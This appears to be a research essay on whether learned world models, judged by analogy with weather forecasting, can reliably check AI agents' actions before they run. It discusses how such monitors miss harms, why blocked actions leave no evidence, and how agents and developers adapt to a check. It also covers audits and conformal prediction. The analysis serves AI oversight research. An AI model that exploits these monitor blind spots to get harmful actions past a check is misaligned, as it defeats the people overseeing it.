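Combining checks does not avoid the need for long tests. If two checks each miss one harmful action in a thousand, together they will miss one in a million only if their errors are independent. In an experiment described by Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independent programs would have. Checks built on similar language models would presumably share many errors too. Proving that two checks almost never fail together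 takes as much testing as proving the same failure rate for a single check.

### Outcomes that companies keep to themselves

Anyone can score a weather forecast against weather stations' reports, but there is no comparable public record of what AI agents' actions led to. The evidence is scattered across the private logs of developers, their customers and the other businesses the agents deal with. These logs may contain passwords and personal data, and companies have little reason to publicize their failures. Even if they shared everything, they would need to agree on what counts as harm and how to compare a lost file with a mistaken payment.

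Littlewood and Strigini described a similar failure in safety-critical software, where they called the lack of documented experience "an important missed opportunity". Nobody had collected figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" of a program later turned out to be false. They wanted ways to counter the commercial incentives for secrecy. Such figures would be valuable for Guaranteed Safe AI, which relies on proofs.

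### Partial substitutes

Several practices could recover some of the missing evidence. The ratings in the table are inferences from the arguments above, not published findings.

| Practice | Blocked actions | Late or untraced harm | Rare catastrophes | No public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging predictions before each action | No | Partly | No | Only if published |
| Running the check without power to block | Mostly | No | No | Only if published |
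| Random audits in test copies | Yes, if the copy is faithful | Partly | Partly | Only if published |
| Recording near misses | No | No | Partly | Only if published |
| Public forecasting tests on world events | No | No | No | For world events only |

A useful log would contain the prediction, the time, the model version and all of the model's inputs. The company could then score the prediction whenever a harm came to light, even a year later. It could also run a new check on old cases, which, as D'Amour points out, is possible with an AI system but not with a human decision maker. However, the new check's training data may include the outcomes of those cases, a risk that predictions logged before the action avoid.

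In silent running, the new check reviews every action, but existing safeguards decide which actions go ahead. AIFS went through something similar before it became operational. The company sees the results of actions that the new check would have blocked, so it can calculate recall directly over the actions that the existing safeguards allow. However, some harm happens that the check could have prevented. That may be tolerable when agents are sorting documents, but hardly when they are moving large sums of money.

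The results of silent running may also stop being valid once the check starts blocking actions, because agents and their developers will adapt to it. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies settings like this, where a model's decisions determine which outcomes people can observe and may also change later cases. A company would therefore need to keep auditing after switching the check on.

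For these audits, Wang and colleagues recommend testing a random sample of the blocked cases at a known rate and weighting each result by one divided by that rate. In the earlier example the rate was 10%, so each of the ten harms counted ten times, giving the estimate of 100. The rate must not depend on the model's own scores, or the audit could include too few of the cases where the model assigns high confidence to a wrong prediction. Wang and colleagues leave open how high the rate must be when the model and the cases keep changing.

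Engineers can also set the clock forward in a test copy. A copy of the server could run through to January in a few hours and reveal that a scheduled program needs the missing logs. But the auditor's program runs somewhere else, and the copy would include it only if somebody already knew about it. Audits in test copies are therefore less reliable for open environments than for self-contained software.

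When no faithful copy is possible, expert judgement may be the best alternative. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) examines predictions of recovery after cardiac arrest, where treatment decisions can leave it unknown whether a patient would have recovered. The study evaluates models on patients with known outcomes as usual, and uses experts' imperfect estimates of what would have happened for the rest. A panel of system administrators could similarly judge a sample of blocked deletions, though they might overlook the same hidden dependencies as the check.

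Near misses are cases in which harm almost happened, such as when a deleted file was restored from a backup before anyone needed it. They are more common than disasters, so a company can learn from them sooner, but inferring the probability of a disaster from them is much harder. Littlewood and Strigini explain that engineers can often test a physical system under more stress than it will meet in use, but that software failures usually come from particular combinations of events that aren't obvious. A company that has restored a hundred files may still know little about the chance that an agent will disable a hospital's network.

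### Public forecasts of world events

Public forecasting tests on subjects such as wars, prices and elections come closest to the daily checking of weather forecasts. The best known is ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes ForecastBench's results, notes that the questions are about events whose outcomes are still unknown, so no model can have seen the answers in training. ForecastBench collects new questions and outcomes every night. Some questions come from prediction markets, and a program generates others from databases of economic, financial and conflict data.

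AI systems have improved quickly on these tests. In an earlier report, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, worse than the 0.081 of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the accuracy of systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. Cassi's was also the first AI system to rank above them on market questions.

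The human scores come from 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with answers to newer questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that this measures improving AI systems against a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

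A separate contest against live human opponents had similar results. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within the range of chance. The professionals' lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still did better individually than every AI system.

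These results are good evidence that AI can make accurate probability forecasts about an open environment. They are weaker evidence for an action check, partly because entrants were given market prices for the market questions, and no market offers a price for the chance that deleting a particular folder will cause harm. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench entrants with the market prices they had been given. As of 11 August 2026, none had beaten those prices after a correction for the number of entrants tested, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

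Success on one type of question also may not carry over to another. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But checking an action requires answering conditional questions about what will happen if an agent takes it. AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. A new test should give a better measure within a few months.

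A conditional forecast can be correct and still mislead about causes, much as ACE2 mixed up the effects of carbon dioxide and sea temperature. In Alexander's example, an opposition party is more likely to win an election when the economy is already bad. A forecaster could then correctly predict a weak economy if that party wins, even though its victory would not cause the weakness.

To measure this difference, the institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times, which gives them the range of outcomes with and without the change. Freeciv is far simpler than the real world, but Alexander argues that the gap between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting may be similar in both.

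## Does past data stay valid in an open environment?

AIFS trains on weather from 1979 to 2022. Those years contain 44 examples of each season and about 64,000 six-hourly states of the atmosphere, and the same physical laws produced all of them. Such a record stays useful only if the environment is stationary. For a world model, this means the same action in the same situation is as likely to lead to each result this year as it was ten years ago. A stationary environment can still produce new situations. For example, a town can have its hottest day ever without any change in how air, heat and moisture interact.

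### How quickly weather data age

Researchers can measure how fast data go out of date by training a model on old weather and testing it on later years. In *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023), a version of NeuralGCM trained only on data from 1979 to 2000 predicted the large-scale pressure pattern about as well 20 years later as at the start. NeuralGCM's physical equations may have helped. A version of GraphCast, which has no such equations, was trained on data up to 2017 and was a few percent less accurate on 2022 weather.

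Google DeepMind had found a similar effect in *GraphCast* (2022). The company trained four versions of the model on data starting in 1979 and ending in 2017, 2018, 2019 or 2020, and tested them all on 2021. The oldest version was still competitive with HRES, but training on data up to 2020 improved the results. The reason is unclear. GraphCast receives neither the year nor the composition of the atmosphere as input, so recent data may help it represent a changing climate. But *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024) points out that recent data also come from more and better observations.

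The oldest data seem to neither help nor harm forecasts much. When ECMWF researchers added the ocean surface to AIFS, they had to drop 14 years of training data because their ocean record began only in 1993. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* reports that this had a negligible effect on the forecasts. For its current ensemble, ECMWF trains the model on data from 1979 to 2022, then fine-tunes it on data from 2018 to 2024. The atmosphere is therefore only approximately stationary, but retraining every year or so seems to be enough to keep up with its changes.

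The most abrupt change to affect AIFS was the 2026 software upgrade of the IFS, which made AIFS's forecasts worse until ECMWF retrained the model. ECMWF (2026) reports that the new analysis was more accurate than the old one, so AIFS had presumably learned to compensate for errors particular to the old one.

### Changes in software, laws and behaviour

On the web, people often replace components that a world model has learned about. Suppose an agent has pressed the "cancel" button on a supplier's website 10,000 times, cancelling one order each time. If the supplier then redesigns the site so that the same button closes the customer's account, the 10,000 examples are worse than none, because they lead the model to predict the wrong outcome with high confidence. A new law can have the same effect. If a law that takes effect on Tuesday requires a company to keep its server logs for two years,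 a deletion that was legal on Monday becomes illegal, although nothing on the server has changed. A world model could handle such changes if its inputs included the website's code and the text of the law, but nobody can list every variable of this kind.

People also adapt to policies. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships observed under one policy could not safely be used to predict the effects of another, because people would change their behaviour when the policy changed (now called the Lucas critique). Suppose a shop's staff review every refund claim, and claims under $50 cost the shop $10,000 a month. An AI agent proposes to save staff time by paying these claims automatically. A model trained on the shop's records might predict that these claims will still cost about $10,000 a month, but customers who discover that nobody checks will probably claim more. The records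 are accurate, but more records of this kind would not help, because they describe customers who expected a review.

Economists have tried to avoid this problem by modelling people's goals and constraints, which should change less than their behaviour. This is already difficult for a whole economy, and checking an action might require doing it for a single shop's customers.

AI systems are likely to speed up these changes. Dalrymple and colleagues write that powerful AI will probably create unprecedented situations, so designers should assume that future data will differ from past data. That seems a sensible default, since if most refund claims came from customers' own AI agents, for example, records of human customers would be a poor guide. Data for checking AI agents might go out of date faster as the agents improve and become more widely used.

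### When a prediction changes the outcome

Unlike a storm, a borrower may respond to a prediction such as a credit score. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

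Let θ be a model's parameters, *D*(θ) the distribution of the data that arise when people act on that model's predictions, and ℓ the model's error on one case *Z*. A model with parameters θ* is performatively stable if

θ* = argmin over θ of E[ ℓ(*Z*; θ) ], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θ*)

No other model has a lower average error on the data that using this model produces, so retraining on that data would give back the same model.

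Suppose 10% of a bank's borrowers would default if the bank predicted no risk at all, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises interest rates enough to add 0.2 points to the default rate. If the bank predicts *p*, the true rate is then

*q* = 0.10 + 0.2*p*

The bank first predicts that 10% of borrowers will default, and 12% do. It retrains the model and predicts 12%, and 12.4% default. After a few more rounds, the prediction settles at 12.5%, which matches the actual default rate.

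This stable model is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score of 0.109 is not the best possible. If the bank predicted zero risk for everyone, interest rates would fall, only 10% of borrowers would default, and the Brier score would improve to 0.100. A proper score rewards honest probabilities only if the forecasts do not affect the outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable models are close to the best-scoring ones under certain conditions, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which a stable model can be arbitrarily worse.

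Retraining settles in the bank example because the default rate depends only weakly on the prediction. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always settles if this dependence is weak enough and the error function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point). A neural network's error function generally isn't. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is always 0 if the model predicts one half or more and always 1 if it predicts less, so each retrained model reverses the last one's prediction.

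An action check could get into a similar cycle. Suppose it blocks one kind of payment because fraudsters use it, and the fraudsters switch to other kinds. The next version learns from recent data that the blocked kind is safe and allows it, and the fraudsters return. The theory also assumes that a given model always produces the same data. On the real web, sites, laws and users also change, so a model that reached a stable point might not stay there.

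### What happened to flu and COVID-19 forecasts

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated flu activity in the United States from what people searched for on Google. To build it, Google compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and kept the terms that matched best. The system missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual flu season, and Google revised it. The revised version overestimated flu activity in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. Early in 2013, its estimate of the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double the CDC's.

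Part of the trouble was overfitting. Among 50 million search terms, many will match the flu record by chance or because they also become popular every winter. Google also changed its search engine. In 2011 it began to suggest additional search terms, and by early 2012 it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Both changes probably led to more searches about flu, whether or not more people were ill.

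A simple projection from the CDC's earlier reports had an average error about 36% smaller than that of Google Flu Trends. Combining the two sources, with regular corrections for recent errors, reduced the error to about half that of Google Flu Trends alone. The search data were still useful, but only when combined with an independent measurement that arrived every week.

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from dozens of teams and combined them into an ensemble. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) found that the ensemble had 39% less error on deaths than a baseline that repeated the latest weekly figure. The ensemble's 95% intervals, which should contain the true number 95% of the time, contained it 90% of the time overall but less than 80% of the time in some waves, including those in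 North Dakota and Florida. The models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling.

Cases were harder to forecast than deaths. Rising cases give some warning of rising deaths, but forecasters had no equally clear early sign that cases would rise. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues evaluated 9.7 million forecasts in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (2024). As cases grew in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, the 95% intervals contained the true number less than half the time. Across the states, only seven of 22 teams' models scored better than the baseline. The CDC stopped publishing the case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set, the true numbers fell outside the 95% intervals in most places, even one week ahead.

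Some of this decline is a selection effect like the one for record temperatures, because the evaluators identified the turning points afterwards. But selection cannot explain all of it, because most models' intervals for cases were also too narrow over the whole period.

It is harder to tell how much of the failure came from changing behaviour. Only three of the 26 models Lopez and colleagues evaluated included changes in social distancing and other habits during the forecast period. New variants and changes in testing also affected the numbers. Turning points would be hard to predict even if nobody changed their behaviour, because a small error in an epidemic's growth rate compounds from week to week.

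Later flu forecasts had similar problems. According to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, 95% intervals from an ensemble of US hospitalisation forecasts contained 86% of outcomes one week ahead in the second season and 78% four weeks ahead. As admissions rose and peaked that winter, only one model's intervals contained more than 80% of outcomes, and that model relied on human judgement. An Australian COVID-19 ensemble did better. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* reports that the ensemble tended to predict peaks that were much too high, but in the examples shown, the real peaks still fell within its intervals, which were sometimes very wide.

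### Retraining and looking for change

Retraining works best when change is slow or when developers can prepare for it, as ECMWF did for the IFS upgrade. When Chantry and colleagues ended AIFS's training with only the five months of data from the upgraded IFS, the model either overfitted or failed to learn the new patterns. Mixing the new data with older data worked better. Developers of an action check for a website are less able to prepare, because the site's owner is unlikely to give them five months of data from its next design.

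The COVID-19 teams could update their forecasts every week, but they still forecast poorly at turning points. An ensemble that gave more weight to recently accurate models did no better than the median of all the models. The team that was most accurate on most measures chose its weights by hand each week, but stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave.

A world model could also learn continuously while in use. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a delivery robot that has trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor and then finds a shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never encountered the forklifts that drive there. Delgrange wants the system to track how reliable its model is in each area, so that it can mark the shortcut as uncertified and collect more data.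 This is a research agenda without results so far. It also depends on the agent being able to collect data safely, which may not be possible. If a "cancel" button now closes accounts, for example, an agent may first discover the change by closing one.

When past data are missing, developers can simulate them. *Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting* tests COVID-19 forecasting models trained without COVID-19 data, including some trained on artificial outbreaks. Developers of action checks could similarly generate thousands of website redesigns, but these would cover only the kinds of change that someone had thought of.

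Another option is an alarm that detects change. Suppose a type of action that used to cause harm once in 1,000 times begins to cause it once in 100 times, and an alarm sounds when at least three of the last 500 actions have caused harm. If people notice each harm immediately, the alarm will typically sound after about 300 actions, three of them harmful. Even when nothing has changed, there is a 1.4% chance at any given moment that the alarm is on. A more sensitive alarm would react sooner but sound by mistake more often.

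Monitoring the environment can give an earlier warning, since a redesigned page looks different before anyone clicks on it. This fails if only the program behind the page has changed. Developers also need to know why the data changed, because if the check's own decisions are causing a cycle, retraining may not end it. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses how to detect changes caused by a model's own predictions.

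### A guarantee about the average

Conformal prediction is a method that uses a model's past errors to put a range around each new prediction. If the order of the data carries no information, a 90% range will contain the outcome with a probability of 90%. That condition fails when the environment changes over time. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, therefore adjust the range after every outcome:

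α(t+1) = α(t) + γ( α − err(t) )

Here α is the share of outcomes the user is willing to miss, such as 10%, and α(t) is the setting that determines the current range. A lower α(t) gives a wider range. err(t) is 1 if the last outcome fell outside its range and 0 if it fell inside. The step size γ controls how fast the method reacts, and Gibbs and Candès use 0.005. With a 10% target, each miss lowers α(t) by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005.

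They prove that, whatever process generates the data, the share of misses after *T* predictions satisfies

| misses/*T* − α | ≤ ( max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ ) / (*T*γ)

If α(1) is also 10%, the right-hand side is 181/*T*, so guaranteeing a miss rate within one percentage point of the target takes 18,100 predictions. That is about 50 years of daily forecasts, or 26 minutes for agents that take a million actions a day, if the outcomes are known immediately.

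Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. With a fixed setting, the ranges failed badly for some stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive ranges stayed close to 90% coverage for all 12. But they measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days, so a few very bad weeks could go unnoticed in the average.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as a weaker guarantee than the usual one, because it applies to the average over the whole stream of data. If a website changes so much that every outcome falls outside the method's range, then starting from a setting of 10%, the method can miss 23 times in a row before α(t) drops below zero and the range becomes unlimited. All 23 misses could be harmful actions that the check allowed. The unlimited range that follows contains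 every possible outcome, so it doesn't help in deciding whether to allow the next action.

A larger step size would shorten the run of misses but make the ranges swing between too wide and too narrow. No step size controls which outcomes the method misses. A check could meet its 10% target exactly while missing every harmful outcome, if harmful outcomes made up less than 10% of the total. The rule also requires feedback on whether each prediction was right, so actions that the check has blocked provide no data for it.

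## What does physics supply that open environments lack?

Learned weather models depend on theory, although people sometimes cite them as evidence that enough data can replace it. Meteorologists spent decades combining theory with scattered measurements to make a complete record of the atmosphere, and neural networks then learned from that record. The web, firms and cities have no comparable record.

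### How ERA5 fills the gaps

Weather stations, ships, balloons, aircraft and satellites measure the atmosphere at irregular places and times. According to *Reanalysis methods at ECMWF* (Bell, 2026), ERA5 uses about 17,000 observations a day for 1940 and 26 million a day for 2021. Even 26 million observations a day leave gaps, because a quarter-degree grid has more than a million points. Hourly values of one quantity at one height come to about 25 million a day, and ERA5 covers many quantities at many heights.

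ECMWF fills the gaps by data assimilation, which works through the past in 12-hour windows. A physics-based model starts from the estimate for the previous window and makes a short forecast, called the first guess. A program calculates what each instrument should have measured if the first guess were right, and compares this with the actual measurement. It then adjusts the first guess to find the best compromise between the forecast and the observations. The result, called the analysis, goes into the record, and the next forecast starts from it.

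The best compromise is the state *x* with the lowest cost *J*:

*J*(*x*) = (*x* − *x*_b)ᵀ **B**⁻¹ (*x* − *x*_b) + (*y* − *h*(*x*))ᵀ **R**⁻¹ (*y* − *h*(*x*))

Here *x*_b is the first guess, *y* contains the observations, and *h* converts a state into the readings that instruments would give. **B** and **R** describe the typical errors of the first guess and of the observations. Departing from an unreliable source carries a smaller penalty than departing from a reliable one.

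Suppose the first guess for a town is 10 °C, with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer with a typical error of 1 degree reads 13 °C. Then

*J*(*x*) = (*x* − 10)²/2² + (*x* − 13)²/1²

which is lowest at 12.4 °C, so the thermometer has raised the estimate by 2.4 degrees. **B** also describes how errors in different places are related. If the first guess has errors of the same typical size in a nearby valley, with a correlation of 0.5 to those in the town, the estimate for the valley rises by 1.2 degrees, although nobody measured the temperature there.

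The physics-based model also spreads information through time and between quantities. The adjusted state must follow the model's equations over the 12 hours, so a pressure reading at noon can correct the winds at nine in the morning. Learned models then pick up these physical relationships from the finished data, as Lean, Alexe and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning from nature*.

They can pick up the physics-based model's mistakes in the same way. Bell describes one in ERA5 from 2000 to 2006, when the model was too cold in the lower stratosphere. A routine that corrects for biased satellite instruments attributed part of the model's error to the satellites. The effect was about 0.4 °C, which is large for an average, and ECMWF issued a corrected version for those years.

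### Where learned models still depend on physics

Physics-based modelling gives learned weather models their training data and starting states. Beucler and colleagues note that learned forecasts for several weeks ahead often also take physics-based forecasts as inputs. If physics-based modelling got worse, learned models would lose good data, good starting states and strong baselines for comparison.

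The starting state may matter more than the forecasting model. *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the meteorologist George Craig that better models could extend useful forecasts by one or two days, while better starting states could extend them by four or five. In an experiment that ECMWF reported in August 2026, researchers withheld various kinds of observations from the assimilation, which produces the starting state. In most cases this harmed the learned forecasts more than the physics-based ones, though the learned forecasts remained better overall.

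Demand for reanalysis has therefore grown. ECMWF has begun producing ERA5's successor, ERA6, and expects to publish the first part, covering 2007 onwards, in late 2027.

### Learning from observations alone

Boucher and colleagues report that ERA5 uses less than 5% of the available observations, so a model trained directly on observations might find information ERA5 leaves out. ECMWF's GraphDOP (Alexe, Boucher and colleagues, 2024) is an attempt to do this. It takes all the observations from one 12-hour window and predicts those in the next, without using a reanalysis at any stage.

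Boucher, Alexe and colleagues compared GraphDOP with the IFS at the same resolution for June 2022 in *AI-DOP*. In the Northern Hemisphere outside the tropics, GraphDOP's near-surface temperature forecasts started with a typical error of 1.8 °C, against 2.4 °C for the IFS, and stayed more accurate until day four. Its near-surface wind forecasts were better for all ten days. Higher up, the two systems were about equal for the first 24 to 36 hours, then the IFS was better. GraphDOP's errors were larger in winter, which the researchers attribute partly to a shortage of observations of winter conditions such as snow.

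A related model, AIFS-DOP, has produced a trial reanalysis for 1981 to 2022 from observations alone. ECMWF's *Machine learning opens new opportunities for global reanalysis* reports that generating all 42 years took one working day. When the trial reanalysis and ERA5 were compared at a consistent resolution against observations that neither had used, their errors for high-level winds were close. The trial reanalysis was too humid in some very dry regions, and its hurricanes were too weak, as expected with grid points 112 km apart. ECMWF still plans to rely on ERA5 and ERA6.

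*Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) presents ObsCast, a model that forecasts up to 18 hours ahead for the contiguous United States. It uses no output from physics-based models, either in training or when forecasting. Near the ground, its errors were mostly smaller than those of three operational physics-based models, including the US weather service's detailed regional model, though the regional model was slightly better at temperature beyond 14 hours.

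So a neural network can learn a good deal about the atmosphere without a physics-based model to fill the gaps, but it seems to need dense measurements. In *WeatherNext 3*, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) trained Google's latest weather model partly on raw station readings and found strong biases where stations are scarce, such as in the Andes and the Himalayas. They greatly reduced these biases by adding 2,000 made-up "pseudo-stations" for each hour, with readings taken from ERA5 and ECMWF's physics-based forecasts.

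Physics also contributes before training starts. Beucler and colleagues point out that even systems built to learn from observations use some products that embed physical modelling. The designers of weather satellites also used physics to decide which quantities were worth measuring. Someone predicting an economy from observations alone would first have to decide what to observe without that guidance.

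### What a small constraint can do

Developers can also build a piece of physics into a learned model. The layers that prevent impossible rainfall in AIFS are simple. One replaces any negative total with zero. Another treats rain from convection as a share of the total:

convective rain = min(1, max(0, *c*)) × total rain

Whatever number *c* the network produces, the share stays between 0 and 1, so convective rain can never exceed total rain.

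To find out how much the limit on total rainfall had helped, Moldovan and colleagues retrained the new AIFS without it. In tests on summer 2023, this version predicted rain about as well as the old AIFS, so the limit accounted for most of the improvement. Their explanation is that, with the limit, the network no longer has to produce exactly zero for a dry day, because any negative number will do. Before the final layer, its values are strongly negative over the Sahara and rise towards zero near areas of rain.

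A constraint rules out only the errors its designers thought to forbid. The limits on rainfall could not have prevented the false rain over the Fens, because 2 mm of rain is possible there. ACE2 is constrained to conserve dry air and balance its moisture budget, but a version of it still violated conservation of energy when carbon dioxide suddenly quadrupled. Hybrid climate models build in more of the physics. CliMA, for example, uses physical equations for large-scale motion and learned components for processes such as turbulence, within a framework that conserves air, water and energy.

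Researchers can also compare a learned weather model's workings with physics. Higgs (2026) asks whether the logic such a model has learned is physically sensible or "merely statistically convenient". One test is to calculate how much a forecast would change if each input changed slightly. Meteorologists have long done this for physics-based models, so they can see whether the two kinds of model respond to the same inputs. A world model of a company would have no physics-based counterpart to compare it with.

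### Why no natural system is closed

In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued that nobody can prove that a model of a natural system is true, because natural systems are never closed. They called a system closed if everything that bears on the result is known and included, as in arithmetic or formal logic. This is broader than the usual meaning in physics, where a closed system is one that exchanges no matter with its surroundings.

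One reason is missing information. To model groundwater, for example, geologists need to know how easily water passes through the rock at every point, but they can measure this only at some points. Their measurements also depend on further assumptions, so if the model's prediction fails, the fault could lie in the theory, the measurements or any of these assumptions.

A successful prediction doesn't prove that a model is true either, because a different model could have made the same prediction. A model's errors can also cancel out. Suppose the flow of groundwater equals the rock's permeability times the slope of the water table, in convenient units. The true values are 2 and 3, but a model uses 3 and 2. Both give a flow of 6, so the model fits the observations. If a new well then adds 3 to the slope, the true flow becomes 2 × 6 = 12, while the model predicts 3 × 5 = 15. The model was right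 until somebody intervened, and people would consult a world model to predict the effects of interventions.

Oreskes and her co-authors illustrate openness with a person who says she will stay home and work on a paper if it rains. It rains, but she is out because of a death in her family. Her statement was sincere but incomplete, because nobody had thought to mention that circumstance.

They accept that successful predictions can support a model to some degree, but consider models most useful for guiding further study. Where public safety is at stake, they want modellers to show how well a model corresponds to the world and where the correspondence ends. Formal verification is consistent with this view, because its proofs apply within a model, which is closed by construction.

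### Closed enough for a purpose

Forecasters don't seem to need a true model. The ecologist Edward Rykiel argued in *Testing Ecological Models* (1996) that validating a model means showing that it performs well enough for its intended use, and Parker's adequacy-for-purpose view leads to the same conclusion. The record of weather forecasting supports this view. The question then becomes how closed a system has to be for a given use.

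Suppose a system develops according to

*x*(t+1) = *F*( *x*(t), *u*(t) ) + *e*(t)

where *x* is the system's state, *u* contains the known outside influences, *F* is the rule that connects them to the next state, and *e* is the effect of everything left out. On Parker's view, the system would be closed enough if people can estimate *x*, know *u* in advance, and can expect *e* to stay too small to change their decision over the period that matters.

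The global atmosphere meets this test for a ten-day forecast. AIFS describes the atmosphere's state with a short list of quantities, and its outside inputs are mainly sunlight, which astronomers can calculate years ahead, and fixed maps of land and mountains. Over longer periods, more outside influences matter. Bell's list of prescribed inputs for ERA5, which goes back to 1940, includes greenhouse gases, ozone, aerosols, volcanic eruptions, sea temperature and sea ice.

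The test also depends on where one draws the boundary and how far ahead the model forecasts. A region that is nearly closed over three hours may be open over 18. ObsCast's errors grew along the northern edge of the United States at longer lead times, probably because it had too little information about weather arriving from Canada.

### The web, a firm and a city

The table lists what might play the same roles in three open environments. The entries for these environments are inferences.

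| Role | Atmosphere, ten days | Web | Firm | City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | Temperature, wind, humidity, pressure | Pages, plus code and databases that outsiders can't see | Accounts, stock, contracts, staff and what they know | People, vehicles, buildings, pipes |
| Outside influences | Mainly sunlight | News, laws, users, attackers | Customers, suppliers, rivals, regulators | Prices, migration, national politics |
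| Conserved quantities | Air, water and energy, after known exchanges | Almost none | Money and goods, if the books are complete | People, vehicles and water, after arrivals and departures |
| Record of past states | ERA5, hourly since 1940 | Archived copies of some pages | Ledgers, emails and logs | Censuses, traffic counts, bills |

The atmosphere has hidden variables too, since most of it goes unmeasured at any moment, but physical laws connect what people measure to what they don't. For example, wind and pressure are nearly in balance away from the equator and the ground, so people can infer much about the wind from a map of pressure. ECMWF found that AIFS-DOP had learned this balance from observations. In a firm, no such law connects the accounts to a clause in a contract the model hasn't seen.

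Intentions are even harder to observe. Suppose a supplier has privately decided to end its contract with a firm if one more payment arrives late. An AI agent proposes delaying a payment by a day to keep the firm's bank balance above a minimum. The firm's records show several late payments without consequences, so a world model would probably predict no harm. The supplier may have good reason to hide its decision during negotiations, and a week earlier it had not yet decided.

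Firms do have something like conservation laws. A ledger must satisfy

closing cash = opening cash + receipts − payments

and developers could build this rule into a world model, much as ECMWF limited rainfall in AIFS. A model that predicted a payment of $400 and a fall in cash of $300, with no receipts, would then be impossible. But the books balance equally well whether the $400 goes to a supplier or a fraudster. Knowing the total mass of air doesn't tell forecasters where a storm will go either; for that they have the equations of motion. Economists and sociologists have found many regularities, but no equations that predict a particular firm's next week from its present state.

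This also makes it hard to create a record where none exists. Data assimilation needs a reasonably good forecasting model from the start, because the model's first guess fills most of the gaps in the observations. Meteorologists had such a model long before they trained neural networks on its output. Building an ERA5 for a city would first require a good model of the city, and anyone who had one would have less need to learn another from the record.

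GraphDOP and ObsCast suggest getting around this by learning directly from observations. *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) lists sparse coverage and the difficulty of capturing the full state as major challenges for this approach even in meteorology. The Andes have few weather stations because they are remote, but in a city or an economy, companies and criminals often withhold the very facts that would reveal a harm. More data from cooperative sources would not supply those facts, and there may be no trustworthy model for generating pseudo-stations.

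### Computers are an exception

A computer's state is the contents of its memory, storage and processor, and an administrator can copy all of it. Engineers designed the rules that take the computer from one state to the next, so those rules are known exactly. If two identical copies of a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) receive the same inputs at the same points in their execution, they will do the same thing.

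An administrator can therefore run one copy with a proposed action and another without it, and compare the results. Meteorologists can do this only inside a model, because there is only one atmosphere and they cannot reset it to an earlier state.

For an exact comparison, the administrator must also control everything that enters from outside, including clock time, random numbers and messages from other machines. Replaying recorded messages works only while the copy sends the same requests as the original. If deleting a server's old logs makes it send a new request to a supplier's computer, the recording contains no reply. The administrator then also needs a copy of the supplier's computer, or a model of how the supplier would respond.

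## Can a world model judge actions unlike those it learned from?

To check an agent's action, a world model has to estimate what the action will cause, whereas a weather forecast estimates what will happen if nobody intervenes. Records of past actions can be a poor guide to an action's effects, because the people who acted usually had reasons that the records leave out.

### Seeing an action and choosing one

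Suppose a company has 1,000 old log folders, and somebody still needs 200 of them. Staff ask around before deleting a folder, but nobody records these conversations. They delete 606 folders, including 6 that somebody needs, by mistake. A world model trained on the company's records learns that deleting an old folder does harm about 1% of the time. If an AI agent at a similar company deletes old folders at random without asking anybody, 20% of its deletions will do harm.

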